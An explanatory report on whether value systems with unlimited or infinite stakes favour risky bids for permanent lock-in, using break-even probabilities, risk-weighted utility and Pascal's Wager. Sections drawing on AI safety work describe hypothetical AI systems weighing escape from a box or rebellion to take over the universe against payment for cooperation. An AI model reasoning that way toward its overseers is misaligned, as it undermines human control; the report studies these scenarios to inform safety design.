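# Why ideologies that claim unlimited stakes may be drawn to permanent lock-in

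## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some religions, moral theories and political creeds give their followers a goal that partial success comes nowhere near meeting, either because more is always proportionally better or because something infinitely valuable is at stake. Others have goals that are much easier to satisfy. According to one argument about humanity's long-term future, people with the first kind of goal will rationally accept worse odds in a bid for permanent control of the world than people who would be happy with a share of it.

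Two hypothetical groups, the Homesteaders and the Expanders, receive the same offer. Each can safely have a tenth of the world's resources without further struggle, or give up that tenth and bid for everything, forever, with nothing left if the bid fails. The odds are the same for both. The Homesteaders want to live by their own customs, bring up their children in them and worship in peace. A tenth of the world's resources is enough for nearly all of that, so they have much to lose and little to gain, and they will bid only if success is almost certain. The Expanders want as many happy people as possible to exist, and a tenth of the resources supports only a tenth as many people as the whole would. They may bid even if they will probably fail. The Expanders choose differently because they value the other nine tenths much more, and nothing in the example makes them crueller, angrier or more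 deluded than the Homesteaders.

### How much is enough

A value system here means a religion, moral theory or political creed, seen as a ranking of possible futures that guides its holders' choices. A ranking alone does not settle how to treat a gamble, because it leaves open how much better one future is than another. A value function specifies this by giving each outcome a number. The introductory essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses a version that suits the two groups well. It takes the quantity of resources an agent controls and returns how good an outcome the agent could reach with them. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

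The shape of the function matters most. With diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so the curve flattens. Someone who maximises expected value with such a curve will be risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to have such preferences, gives the example of choosing $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

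The Homesteaders have a satiable value system, meaning that they get most of what they want from a limited amount of resources or control, and further gains add little. The Expanders have a linear one, so twice the resources or control is always worth twice as much to them. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, shows how demanding a linear view becomes at the largest scale. A civilisation from Earth could in principle affect some 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value within reach.

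A group is satiable in practice only if its values have a ceiling that it can get near with the resources available. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, the part humanity can influence may be so small that value rises almost linearly with resources over that range. A group with this view would then act much like an Expander.

An infinite-stakes value system holds some outcome, such as salvation, to be worth more than any finite amount of anything else. Under a linear system, by contrast, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. People with infinite stakes do not necessarily want much control over the world. *Governance by True Believers* (Congleton 2020) models people who rank some duties above their own lives, and separates bounded duties from unbounded ones. A duty to pray several times a day may outrank everything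 else a believer cares about, but it takes only a few minutes to fulfil and requires few resources. Infinite stakes give people a reason to seek total control only where control changes the chance of the infinite good, for instance where believers think that a ruler can save or damn the souls of the ruled. This report uses "unlimited stakes" to cover both linear and infinite stakes where the difference does not matter.

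The break-even probability is the chance of success at which the bid and the safe alternative are equally good. It is high for the Homesteaders and low for the Expanders, and most of the argument depends on the gap between the two.

Whether linear value alone supports risky action depends on how value is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by asking what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be just as good as having the given future for sure. If value is measured this way, a linear value function already includes an attitude to gambles. But many people who say that two flourishing planets are twice as good as one mean only to compare the planets. They could still think it wrong or foolish to stake one planet on a chance of two. For them, the step from linear value to risky action needs a further principle, that one should maximise expected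 value. Even someone who accepts the ranking of gambles may refuse to act on it. MacAskill notes that a linear view is compatible with a prohibition on taking extreme gambles, however highly it ranks them.

### Lock-in and ordinary power

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers controls the future so firmly that reversal is very unlikely for a very long time. Great power alone is not lock-in, because even a party with a large majority, a church with millions of believers or an emperor without rivals is exposed to the usual causes of political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. A movement can survive all of these and still fail by its founders' standards through value drift, the gradual change in the values of a group,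 its successors or its institutions.

Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by what is likely to happen over periods of at least millions of years. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defined lock-in by whether anyone could still change the key aspects of civilisation's future. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it is often hard to say who has which options. For example, a guardian built to dislike a certain change may be able to make it but never do so.

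No past regime has come near this standard, but the authors argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make such stability technically feasible. Digital copies of a set of values need not degrade, and artificial officials need not age or die. The authors say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

Locked-in values need not be harsh. The same authors suggest that people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights permanent, or to build institutions that stay stable against everything except democratic voting and moral reflection. Lock-in also need not cover the whole world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay on the dangers of extreme creeds, considers futures in which fanatical regimes hold a small part of the universe indefinitely while other powers hold the rest.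 The Expanders are therefore seeking both more of the world and more time in control of it. The Homesteaders may also care about time, and would probably give something up to make their tenth permanent, but they have no reason to risk it to gain the rest.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The thought that unlimited stakes lead to lock-in can mean at least three things:

- The rationality claim: given a value system with unlimited stakes, a risky bid for permanent control can be the right choice where holders of a satiable system should refuse it.
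- The behaviour claim: real believers in such value systems do accept more risk for the sake of permanent control.
- The selection claim: the groups that succeed in locking in their values are disproportionately groups of this kind.

No single work sets out all three as one argument. Different writers have supplied the pieces, often while discussing something else.

The rationality claim has the clearest support. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, against the certainty of a very pleasant society confined to the solar system. On a view that is linear in resources, the gamble ranks far higher, because the solar system is a tiny part of what a civilisation could reach. Finnveden and his co-authors connect such values to permanence. People whose values have no diminishing returns and no discount for distant times would mainly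 care that most resources in space go to good use, which makes long-term stability "a critical purchase" for them. The same passage allows that satiable values can also favour securing stability, once a society is so rich that it gives up little else to do so. Neither discussion is about a group seizing power. The nearest match to the Homesteaders and the Expanders is in *Risk-Averse AIs*, where an AI system chooses between steady payment for its work and a rebellion that might win it the universe. If the system values resources linearly and has a fair chance of winning, only an astronomical payment will make cooperation the better option, whereas modest wages are enough if its returns diminish.

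All these comparisons are between two options, but real rivals usually have more. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting on to win everything.

The behaviour claim needs evidence about people, and a good argument for the rationality claim doesn't establish it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes closest to asserting it. The essay describes most people as satisficers, who are content with a good enough result, and fanatics as more likely to maximise, think on a grand scale and want their current values made permanent. *Risk-Averse AIs* instead considers restraint, remarking that diminishing returns are plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

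A serious difficulty for the claim is that devout people may not weigh stakes against probabilities at all. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* describes sacred values as a way to avoid trade-offs, just as people who don't drink never have to ask whether they have had enough. A believer who follows rules may refuse an excellent gamble because the rules forbid it, or join a hopeless revolt because they require it, with little regard for the odds. Congleton's model also leaves room for believers with no wish to dominate. It builds on the economist Peter Bernholz's theory that totalitarian rule grows out of "supreme values", which adherents place above life itself. Bernholz adds a second condition, that the adherents want a society in which everyone shares those values. Congleton treats that wish as a feature of only some supreme value systems, and argues that some of the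 most attractive governments in history also rested on supreme duties.

The selection claim depends on how many groups of each kind there are, how often they try for permanent control and how often they succeed. Rage or a sense of duty would also produce attempts, so the claim could be true even if nobody ever calculated an expected value. If nearly all attempts failed, it could be false even in a world full of rational gamblers. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics are more likely to attempt violent seizures of power and plausibly better at them, and Congleton expects groups with shared supreme duties to have less trouble with free riders. But the fanaticism essay also holds that fanatics will probably lose in the long run, since dogma leads them into bad decisions and intolerance costs them allies. *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes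 turn crazy*, an essay about extreme behaviour in two small intellectual communities, uses selection to explain why moderation is common. It argues that cults that drive their members to extremes make enemies and destroy themselves, while moderate religions last for centuries.

### Two meanings of fanaticism

The word "fanaticism" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. One is ideological fanaticism, which describes how people think and behave. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

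In decision theory, expected-value fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain large good. Barrett defines it precisely in *In Defence of Moderation*, crediting earlier work by Wilkinson and by Beckstead and Thomas. For any sure gain of finite value and any probability, however small, there is a larger finite gain that would be better to gamble on at that probability, even though the gamble will almost certainly yield nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the principle, and Barrett sides with moderation. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of either position.

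A mild and doubtful philanthropist who spends a fortune on a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction may be an expected-value fanatic but have none of the traits of an ideological fanatic. The Expanders need not be fanatics in either sense. They already have a tenth of the world, so winning all of it would give them only ten times as much, and if the odds are poor enough, even they should keep their tenth. This minimum chance of success disappears only when the prize has no upper limit or is infinite.

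Ideological fanatics may not think they are gambling. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that religious fanatics often believe God is on their side, and that secular ones may trust in some force of history. If a prophet convinces the Homesteaders that their bid cannot fail, they will make it even though their value functions are still satiable. This makes the behaviour claim hard to test against history, because a reckless bid for power looks the same from outside whether its leaders placed unlimited value on winning or misjudged their chances.

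### Stakes that people claim and stakes that they believe

The rationality claim applies to the values that actually guide someone's choices, but historians and pollsters can mostly observe only what people say. The fanaticism essay, which relies heavily on surveys, acknowledges that stated support for violence may be "cheap talk", and that respondents may also hide views they expect others to condemn. Membership in a movement is no better a guide to people's values. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members, but the essay estimates that most are careerists and perhaps 5 to 25 per cent are true believers. It cites a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis in which 40 per cent of members professed belief in feng shui, which conflicts with Marxist materialism.

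Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. Talk of infinite or world-historical stakes attracts devoted followers and makes threats more believable, since opponents find it hard to dismiss someone who seems ready to lose everything. The leader may privately be as satiable as any Homesteader, wanting only a long reign and a comfortable old age. Such a leader would take the safe tenth if free to choose, but may not be free, because followers who fully believe the doctrine can treat a settlement as treason, and rivals within the movement can win support away from anyone who proposes one by demanding more.

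## How the shape of a value system sets the risk it will accept

A short calculation gives the point at which the Homesteaders and the Expanders should each switch from the safe tenth to the bid. Let x be the fraction of the world's resources that a group controls and v(x) the value it places on controlling that much, with v(0) = 0. A bid for total control succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the group with nothing, so its expected value is p × v(1). The alternative is a sure share s, which has the value v(s). A group that maximises expected value should bid when p × v(1) exceeds v(s), or in other words when

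p > v(s) / v(1)

The ratio on the right, the value of the safe share divided by the value of having everything, is the break-even probability. A group that gets half of what it wants from its share needs at least an even chance of winning, and a group that gets nearly all of it needs near certainty.

For the Expanders, v(x) = x, so if they are sure of a tenth of the resources, a bid for the whole breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success. If returns diminish gently, as with v(x) = √x, a tenth of the resources has about 32 per cent of the value of the whole, and the break-even chance rises to 32 per cent. The Homesteaders are represented by a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, such as v(x) = 1 − exp(−50x). A tenth of the world gives them about 99 per cent of the value of the whole, so they should refuse any bid with a lower chance of success than that.

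How strongly a group cares doesn't change the risk it will accept, provided that v already includes everything the group might lose. If the Homesteaders came to care a thousand times more about their customs, v(s) and v(1) would both grow a thousandfold and their ratio would stay the same. They might work harder to defend their tenth, but they would have no new reason to stake it.

The size of the safe share matters a great deal:

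| Safe share | Break-even, v = x | Break-even, v = √x | Break-even, v = 1 − exp(−50x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

Diminishing returns always put the threshold for gambling above the linear one, because the first part of the world a group acquires is worth more to it than an average part. But a group with satiable values becomes very cautious only once it has close to enough. Homesteaders with only a thousandth of the world's resources should gamble if their chance of winning is about one in twenty.

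Low thresholds also leave less room for error. Suppose the true chance of success is 5 per cent. Expanders with a safe tenth should decline, but they will bid if they overestimate the chance at 15 per cent. Homesteaders with the same tenth would bid only if they mistook the 5 per cent chance for a near certainty.

Diminishing returns give limited protection against risky gambles if value has no ceiling, because a large enough prize will still justify the risk. If the safe amount is one unit and value grows as the square root of the amount, the break-even probability is 10 per cent for a prize of 100 units and 0.1 per cent for a prize of a million, and it keeps falling towards zero as the prize grows. With a ceiling on value it stops falling, because past some point a larger prize adds almost nothing. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives this as a reason to prefer bounded value functions when training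 AI systems. An agent with a suitable ceiling will take a sure $500 over an even chance of any sum, however large.

### When defeat is worse than having nothing

A failed bid may leave a group worse off than if it had never existed, at least by its own lights. Its enemies may enslave its members, or the struggle may ruin the planet. Take the linear case, set the value of total control at 1, and let defeat have the value −L. The expected value of the bid is now p − (1 − p)L, and it beats the safe share when

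p > (s + L) / (1 + L)

If defeat is as bad as victory is good (L = 1), Expanders with a safe tenth need a 55 per cent chance of winning, up from 10 per cent. If defeat is nine times as bad as victory is good, they need 91 per cent. The threshold approaches 100 per cent as L grows without limit, so people who believe losses are unlimited may be more cautious than people who believe gains are. The same penalty barely changes the Homesteaders' threshold, which was already about 99 per cent.

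However, a group that hates its rivals' way of life must count that harm under the safe option as well as in defeat, because the rivals hold nine tenths of the world under the safe option. Suppose the Expanders think each unit of resources in rival hands is as bad as a unit in their own hands is good. Total defeat is then worth −1, and peaceful coexistence is worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. The bid breaks even where p − (1 − p) = −0.8, so p is again 10 per cent. The result is the same however bad the rivals are, provided the harm they do is proportional to what they control. Losses make a linear group more cautious only when defeat brings harms beyond those of living alongside its rivals, such as deaths in the fighting or reprisals.

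A value function that flattens at the top can also fall steeply at the bottom. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a hypothetical AI system that wants to make blue paperclips and prevent red ones, with a strongly curved value function over the difference between the number of blue and red paperclips. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, this system would give up a near certainty of any number of blue ones.

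Such a strong dislike of catastrophe could in principle motivate a system to seize control, if control would prevent the catastrophe. The essay tests this with an independent 20 per cent risk of disaster that only a successful rebellion could remove. A rebellion with even odds of success would halve the risk to 10 per cent. Cooperation leaves the risk at 20 per cent, but the system expects to receive its payment in slightly more than half of those cases and can use it to soften the disaster. That leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of an unsoftened disaster, so the system cooperates. If the payment could not soften a disaster, the same caution would favour rebellion.

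### Infinite stakes

Infinite value seems to lower the threshold to zero. In Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God, the reward for believing is infinite if God exists. *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager* explains that any positive chance of an infinite reward gives belief an infinite expected value, while Pascal takes the expected value of unbelief to be finite. By the same reasoning, if winning a bid for control would secure an infinite good and the safe share offers no chance of it, any p above zero is enough.

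The condition about the safe share is easy to overlook. The same paper describes an objection by the philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek. Someone could decide to roll a die and believe in God only if a certain number comes up. A one-in-six chance of adopting a policy with infinite expected value also has infinite expected value, so this plan scores as highly as simply believing. By the same arithmetic, a safe option with even a slight chance of the infinite good scores as highly as the boldest bid for power, and ordinary expected value gives no reason to choose between them.

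Most people would say that a 90 per cent chance of salvation is better than a 10 per cent chance, and a theory of infinite value should allow for this ranking. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, proposes relative utilities, which represent preferences by comparing outcomes with each other instead of assigning each a single number. The simplest rule that gives the common-sense answer is to choose the option with the higher probability of the infinite good, and to consider finite goods only to break a tie. If the bid gives an overall chance p of the infinite good and the safe option gives q, a believer following this rule should bid only when p exceeds q.

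Here p is the chance of obtaining the infinite good, which may differ from the chance of winning power. Suppose believers think their souls have a 90 per cent chance of salvation if the faith rules the world, 60 per cent if it keeps a safe share, and none if it bids for world rule and loses. A bid that wins with probability w gives them a 0.9w chance of salvation, so w must exceed two thirds before they should prefer it. Although their stakes are infinite, these believers are far more cautious than the Expanders. But suppose defeat would leave their chance of salvation at 60 per cent, because God does not hold a lost war against them. A bid then cannot reduce their chance of salvation, so any chance of victory is enough. The threshold drops from two thirds to zero because of what the doctrine teaches about the defeated, with no change in the value of salvation.

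The claim that any positive chance of an infinite reward is enough to justify the wager faces other objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out that the reward could also come from a supreme pleasure machine that gives people infinite utility whatever they believe. The notes also mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. A believer who takes such possibilities seriously has some chance of infinite reward whether or not they wager for God, and must again compare probabilities. Another reply in the notes is that someone might assign God's existence an infinitesimal probability, meaning one greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability need not be infinite.

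### The argument's origin in work on AI

The link between satiable goals and caution appeared in work on AI well before anyone applied it to ideologies at length. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that acquiring resources would be useful to systems with a wide variety of goals, since resources help with almost anything. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked what this drive implies for a system that might defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such a system is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one. Whether it attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression, so people could reduce the danger by building systems with wants that take few resources to satisfy and by making credible offers to them.

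*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Anna Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, opens with the example of an AI system that is confined to a box and considering escape. If it tries, it has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 per cent chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it receives a reward. If shutdown has no value to the system, it should stay in the box whenever the reward is worth more than 80 per cent of the value of the universe.

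Few people would expect a lollipop to meet that standard, so Salamon asks whether anyone is so risk-averse. Salamon answers partly with a choice credited to Posner, between a certain happy life in the United States and a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most people apparently take the happy life. Salamon would take the gamble, but suggests that even people who would do the same would probably refuse if the chance were one in 10²⁰.

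The more useful example is an agent that values each copy of a particular genome equally, up to a maximum of n copies, and places no value on further copies. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe has room for all the copies the agent wants, so it prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole universe. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the gamble produces 100 billion times as many copies on average, so the agent takes it.

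Between these cases the threshold changes smoothly. Before gambling a safe tenth of the universe, an agent satisfied by a tenth needs certainty of winning, one that could use a fifth needs a 50 per cent chance, and one that could fill the whole universe needs 10 per cent. All three value copies in the same way until they reach their maximum, and differ only in how that maximum compares with what is available.

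Salamon argues that an agent with a still larger maximum might become cautious again, rather than staying at 10 per cent or becoming bolder. Such an agent could assign a probability of, say, 10⁻²⁰ to strange physics opening the way to vastly more resources than the known universe contains. If that would allow it 10²⁰⁰ copies, the tiny chance could outweigh everything it could achieve by ordinary means. The agent would then value ordinary resources mainly for the physics experiments they make possible. The ability to run experiments probably does not grow in proportion to the share of the universe the agent controls, since it would run the most promising ones first. If a tenth of the universe gave it nine tenths of the chance of success that the whole would give, it would need a 90 per cent chance of winning the whole before it gave up the tenth.

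MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar possibility for classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. If they tried to maximise the probability of producing infinite value, they would try the methods most likely to work first, so each further unit of resources would add less. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this settles the matter. If resources could produce infinite value, then on some ways of representing infinities a utilitarian would still want as much of it as possible, and would again value resources roughly linearly.

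Salamon's twist applies only to agents who let a one-in-10²⁰ possibility govern their plans, which is expected-value fanaticism about physics. Such agents might be cautious about war only because they were reckless about everything else. A person with an enormous goal who ignores tiny probabilities would remain an Expander. Still, the example undermines the assumption that larger ambitions always make agents more willing to fight for ordinary resources. The boldest agents in it have goals roughly the size of the universe, while an agent with a far larger goal may prefer to do research in peace.

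In the abstract for the talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman writes that many different value functions lead to risk aversion about resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". This claim is about the possible goals of AI systems, and it gives little evidence of how common Expanders are among human creeds, because people do not adopt creeds at random from the set of possible goals.

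### What it would cost to prevent a rebellion

*Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates the difference with an AI system's choice between paid work and rebellion. Suppose the system values resources linearly and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. Rebellion is then worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer it more than half to make it prefer work.

Even that figure holds only if the system trusts the offer completely. If it thought it had only a 51 per cent chance of receiving what was offered, the offer would have to exceed 0.50 / 0.51, or about 98 per cent of the universe. If it thought the chance was 50 per cent or less, no offer could be better than rebelling.

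For the risk-averse case the essay uses the function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly it becomes satisfied. It has the same form as the curve used above for the Homesteaders. With α = 0.01, the system gets about 63 per cent of all the value it could ever have from its first $100. Its options are:

- Rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of resources worth an arbitrarily large sum and a 50 per cent chance of $0.
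- Cooperate, with a 51 per cent chance that people pay the agreed sum x and a 49 per cent chance that they break their promise and pay $0.

Since value cannot exceed 1, the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is greater than 100 × ln(51), or $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. This is the present value of all future payments to the system, equivalent to about ten cents a day if the system discounts the future at 10 per cent a year.

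The general formula, when the prize is arbitrarily large, is

x > (1/α) × ln(P / (P − S))

where P is the system's estimate of the chance of payment and S its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. With α still at 0.01, raising P from 51 to 90 per cent lowers the price from $394 to about $81. Lowering P towards 50 per cent raises it without limit, though slowly at first: at 50.1 per cent it is still only about $622. Once S equals or exceeds P, no payment is enough.

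A satiable system gets nearly all it wants from a few hundred dollars and only slightly more from the universe, so it chooses whichever option is more likely to deliver. A believer who has some chance of salvation either way makes a similar comparison. Satiable values therefore make an agent cheap to satisfy but don't guarantee its loyalty. Salamon described the same limit in the talk, saying that deals are possible while a system is more likely to receive the reward than to escape, and stop being possible once it is powerful enough to reverse that order. Salamon added that small promises are easier to believe than large ones, especially if people can keep them quickly.

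Much milder risk aversion would also make a deal possible. *Risk-Averse AIs* repeats the calculation with α ten thousand times smaller, and the price of the deal rises by the same factor, to about $3.94 million. This system is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it would look nearly linear in everyday gambles. Someone who watched it bet ordinary sums could easily conclude that it would stake everything on a takeover. Similarly, a human movement's boldness in small ventures may reveal very little about what it would risk to gain the whole world.

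The calculation simplifies by assuming that defeat leaves the system with nothing, that the system cares about outcomes only through its own wealth, and that it follows the function exactly. The essay acknowledges that real systems would only approximate the function. It also considers whether cooperation is the safe option. A system that spent its pay on paperclips might set off unpredictable changes in how many paperclips other people make, whereas after a takeover it would control the number itself. In the essay's example, successful rebellion yields 1,000 extra paperclips, and the system needs enough pay for 392.95 paperclips if the future is otherwise predictable. Allowing any amount of unpredictability in every outcome except a successful takeover raises this only to 393.18.

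### Linear in what?

A goal can be linear in one thing and far from linear in another. The calculation for the Expanders requires value to be proportional to the resources or control that the bid would win. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI system that wants paperclips will treat resources linearly if it values paperclips linearly, correctly believes that each further unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips, and acts on that belief. If any of these conditions fails, its attitude to risk in resources can change.

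The second condition will often fail for people. A missionary faith may value every convert equally, but its first missionaries will probably go where people are most willing to listen, and later ones will get fewer converts for the same effort. If a tenth of the world's resources were enough to win 40 per cent of all the converts the faith could ever make, its break-even probability would be 40 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such effects in their discussion of linear views. They mention that a larger civilisation may also gain from specialisation and trade, which would give it increasing returns. They expect value to become roughly proportional to resources only at very large scales, where one part of the universe is much like another.

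Some goals give a share of the world less than proportional value. If v(x) = x², a safe tenth is worth only a hundredth of the whole, and the break-even probability falls to 1 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views very implausible as theories of how good the future is, partly because people who held them would accept high risks of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly faster. The views are less strange as descriptions of political aims. A movement that wants a world with no unbelievers, or one undivided empire, may see a tenth of the world as hardly better than nothing, which would put its break-even probability close to zero.

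All-or-nothing goals pose a problem for the argument about unlimited stakes, because such a goal need not involve unlimited stakes. Its holders may place only modest value on complete success and attach no importance to anything beyond it. They gamble because partial success is worth so little to them, and a movement can have that attitude about a single holy city as easily as about the universe.

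### Refusing to maximise expected value

The holder must also maximise expected value, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility, which depends on values, probabilities and how much weight a person gives to what happens in the better or worse cases.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (utility 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so the standard theory narrowly favours the start-up.

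We can also treat the same gamble as a series of improvements. The worker is sure of at least 1 unit of utility, and has an 80 per cent chance of 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of a further 1. Buchak applies a risk function r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. With r(p) = p², the 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.64 and the 30 per cent chance a weight of 0.09. The start-up is now worth 3.10, so the worker should take the stable job. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, in this theory, the weight on an outcome depends partly on the probability of getting something strictly better.

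For a bid that yields everything or nothing, the formula becomes r(p) > v(s) / v(1). If the Expanders have the risk function r(p) = p², they need p² to exceed 0.1, so their break-even probability is about 32 per cent. They still think twice the resources would be exactly twice as good, but in this choice they behave just like a group that maximises expected value and values resources by their square root. Someone who saw either group turn down a 25 per cent chance could not tell which kind it was.

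Buchak's theory also allows for people who take more risk than expected value maximisers. With the risk function r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to the better cases, the Expanders would bid at any probability above 1 per cent. So if groups with linear values don't have to maximise expected value, they may accept either more or less risk than the standard calculation implies. Which they do depends on their members' risk functions, which is a question about psychology.

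Critics of Buchak argue that people who weight risks in this way can accept a series of choices that leaves them certain to lose. Buchak replies that none of the arguments for expected utility as the only rational standard succeeds, and denies that the theory is just expected utility with more detailed descriptions of the outcomes. Another common objection concerns the long run. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that if a choice is repeated often enough, many risk-averse agents will prefer to take the gamble with the better average every time, since good and bad luck tend to even out. This objection has little force against caution about a bid for permanent control, because a group that stakes everything and loses has no later rounds for its luck to even out.

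Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* discusses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which strongly suggests that diminishing returns alone cannot account for plausible levels of risk aversion. If someone turns down slightly favourable small bets only because each extra dollar is worth less to them, their value function must flatten so quickly that they would also refuse extremely favourable large bets. The AI system that prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe has a value function of this kind. Most cautious people do not, so some of their caution presumably comes from elsewhere. Armendt also discusses whether a single risk function can apply to all of a person's decisions. If it can't, even careful measurements of how believers gamble with money would not show how they would gamble with the fate of the world.

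Moral rules also break the link. Many people accept side constraints, which are limits on what they may do to bring about good outcomes, such as a rule against killing innocent people. A constraint like this rules out an option before anyone calculates its expected value. If the Expanders could win only by starting a war, and believed that starting one was always wrong, a 90 per cent chance of victory would give them no more reason to bid than a 9 per cent chance.

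But many people allow exceptions to their moral rules when the stakes are high enough. They would not kill one innocent person to save two, but might do so to save a million. A rule with this kind of exception restrains the Homesteaders well, because the extra nine tenths of the world are worth so little to them. It may not restrain the Expanders, whose possible gain could be billions of times larger than any example people considered when they learned the rule. A believer with infinite stakes could meet the exception whenever a bid offered the better chance of salvation. For these groups, a constraint reliably prevents the gamble only if it has no exception for high stakes, or if they refuse to multiply the prize by its probability when deciding whether the exception applies.

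## Why permanence appeals: long horizons, certainty and insurance

The Homesteaders and the Expanders were bidding for permanent control of everything, and permanence was an assumption in the calculations so far. Real power usually ends, and how much a group should risk to keep it longer depends on how far ahead the group looks.

Suppose control yields one unit of value a year, and each year the group has a chance d of losing control permanently. It will keep control for 1/d years on average, so its expected total is 1/d units. If the group also discounts future value at a yearly rate r, the total falls to about 1/(r + d). Discounting and the chance of loss have the same effect in the formula because both make a unit of value in a distant year count for less today.

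| Yearly chance of losing control | Expected total, r = 0 | Expected total, r = 0.1% | Expected total, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| 1% | 100 | 91 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 909 | 33 |

Without discounting, cutting d from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent makes control a hundred times more valuable. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the same cut raises its value only from 25 to about 33.

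These totals give the break-even probability of a gamble for permanence alone. A group that already has control, with d at 1 per cent, could stake that control on a plan that will either cut d to 0.01 per cent or leave the group with nothing. If the group doesn't discount the future, any chance of success above 1 per cent is enough. If it discounts at 3 per cent a year, it needs a chance above 75 per cent. The group can have linear values in both cases, so those values give it a strong reason to gamble for permanence only if it also cares about the distant future.

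Patience alone may not make permanence attractive, because r can also stand for any risk that permanent control would not remove. If a movement cares equally about every future century but thinks each year brings a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe that no ruler could prevent, permanence is worth as little to it as to a group that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year.

The formula also assumes that a group that loses power never gets it back. If two parties alternate in office and govern equally often, each can expect to govern for half of all future years without any lock-in. Permanent rule would only double either party's total, however far ahead it looks, so a patient party with linear values should risk its place in the rotation on a bid for permanent rule only if the bid is more likely than not to succeed. Much of the appeal of permanence to a movement may therefore come from a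 belief that it will never regain power after its next defeat.

Groups can also gain permanence by giving up resources instead of taking risks, for example by ceding territory in return for a treaty that their rivals will respect. The Homesteaders have more to gain from such a deal than the Expanders. On the curve used for them earlier, half of their tenth gives them about 92 per cent of the value of having everything, compared with 99 per cent for the full tenth. If they discount at 3 per cent, and the treaty cuts d from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, giving up half their land raises their expected total by nearly a quarter. The same deal would leave Expanders with the same discount rate a third worse off, because they would lose half of each year's value.

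### Freezing what one already has

The treaty suggests that people who are easily satisfied may want lock-in more than anyone, because it insures what they have. That would be a serious objection to any simple link between unlimited stakes and lock-in.

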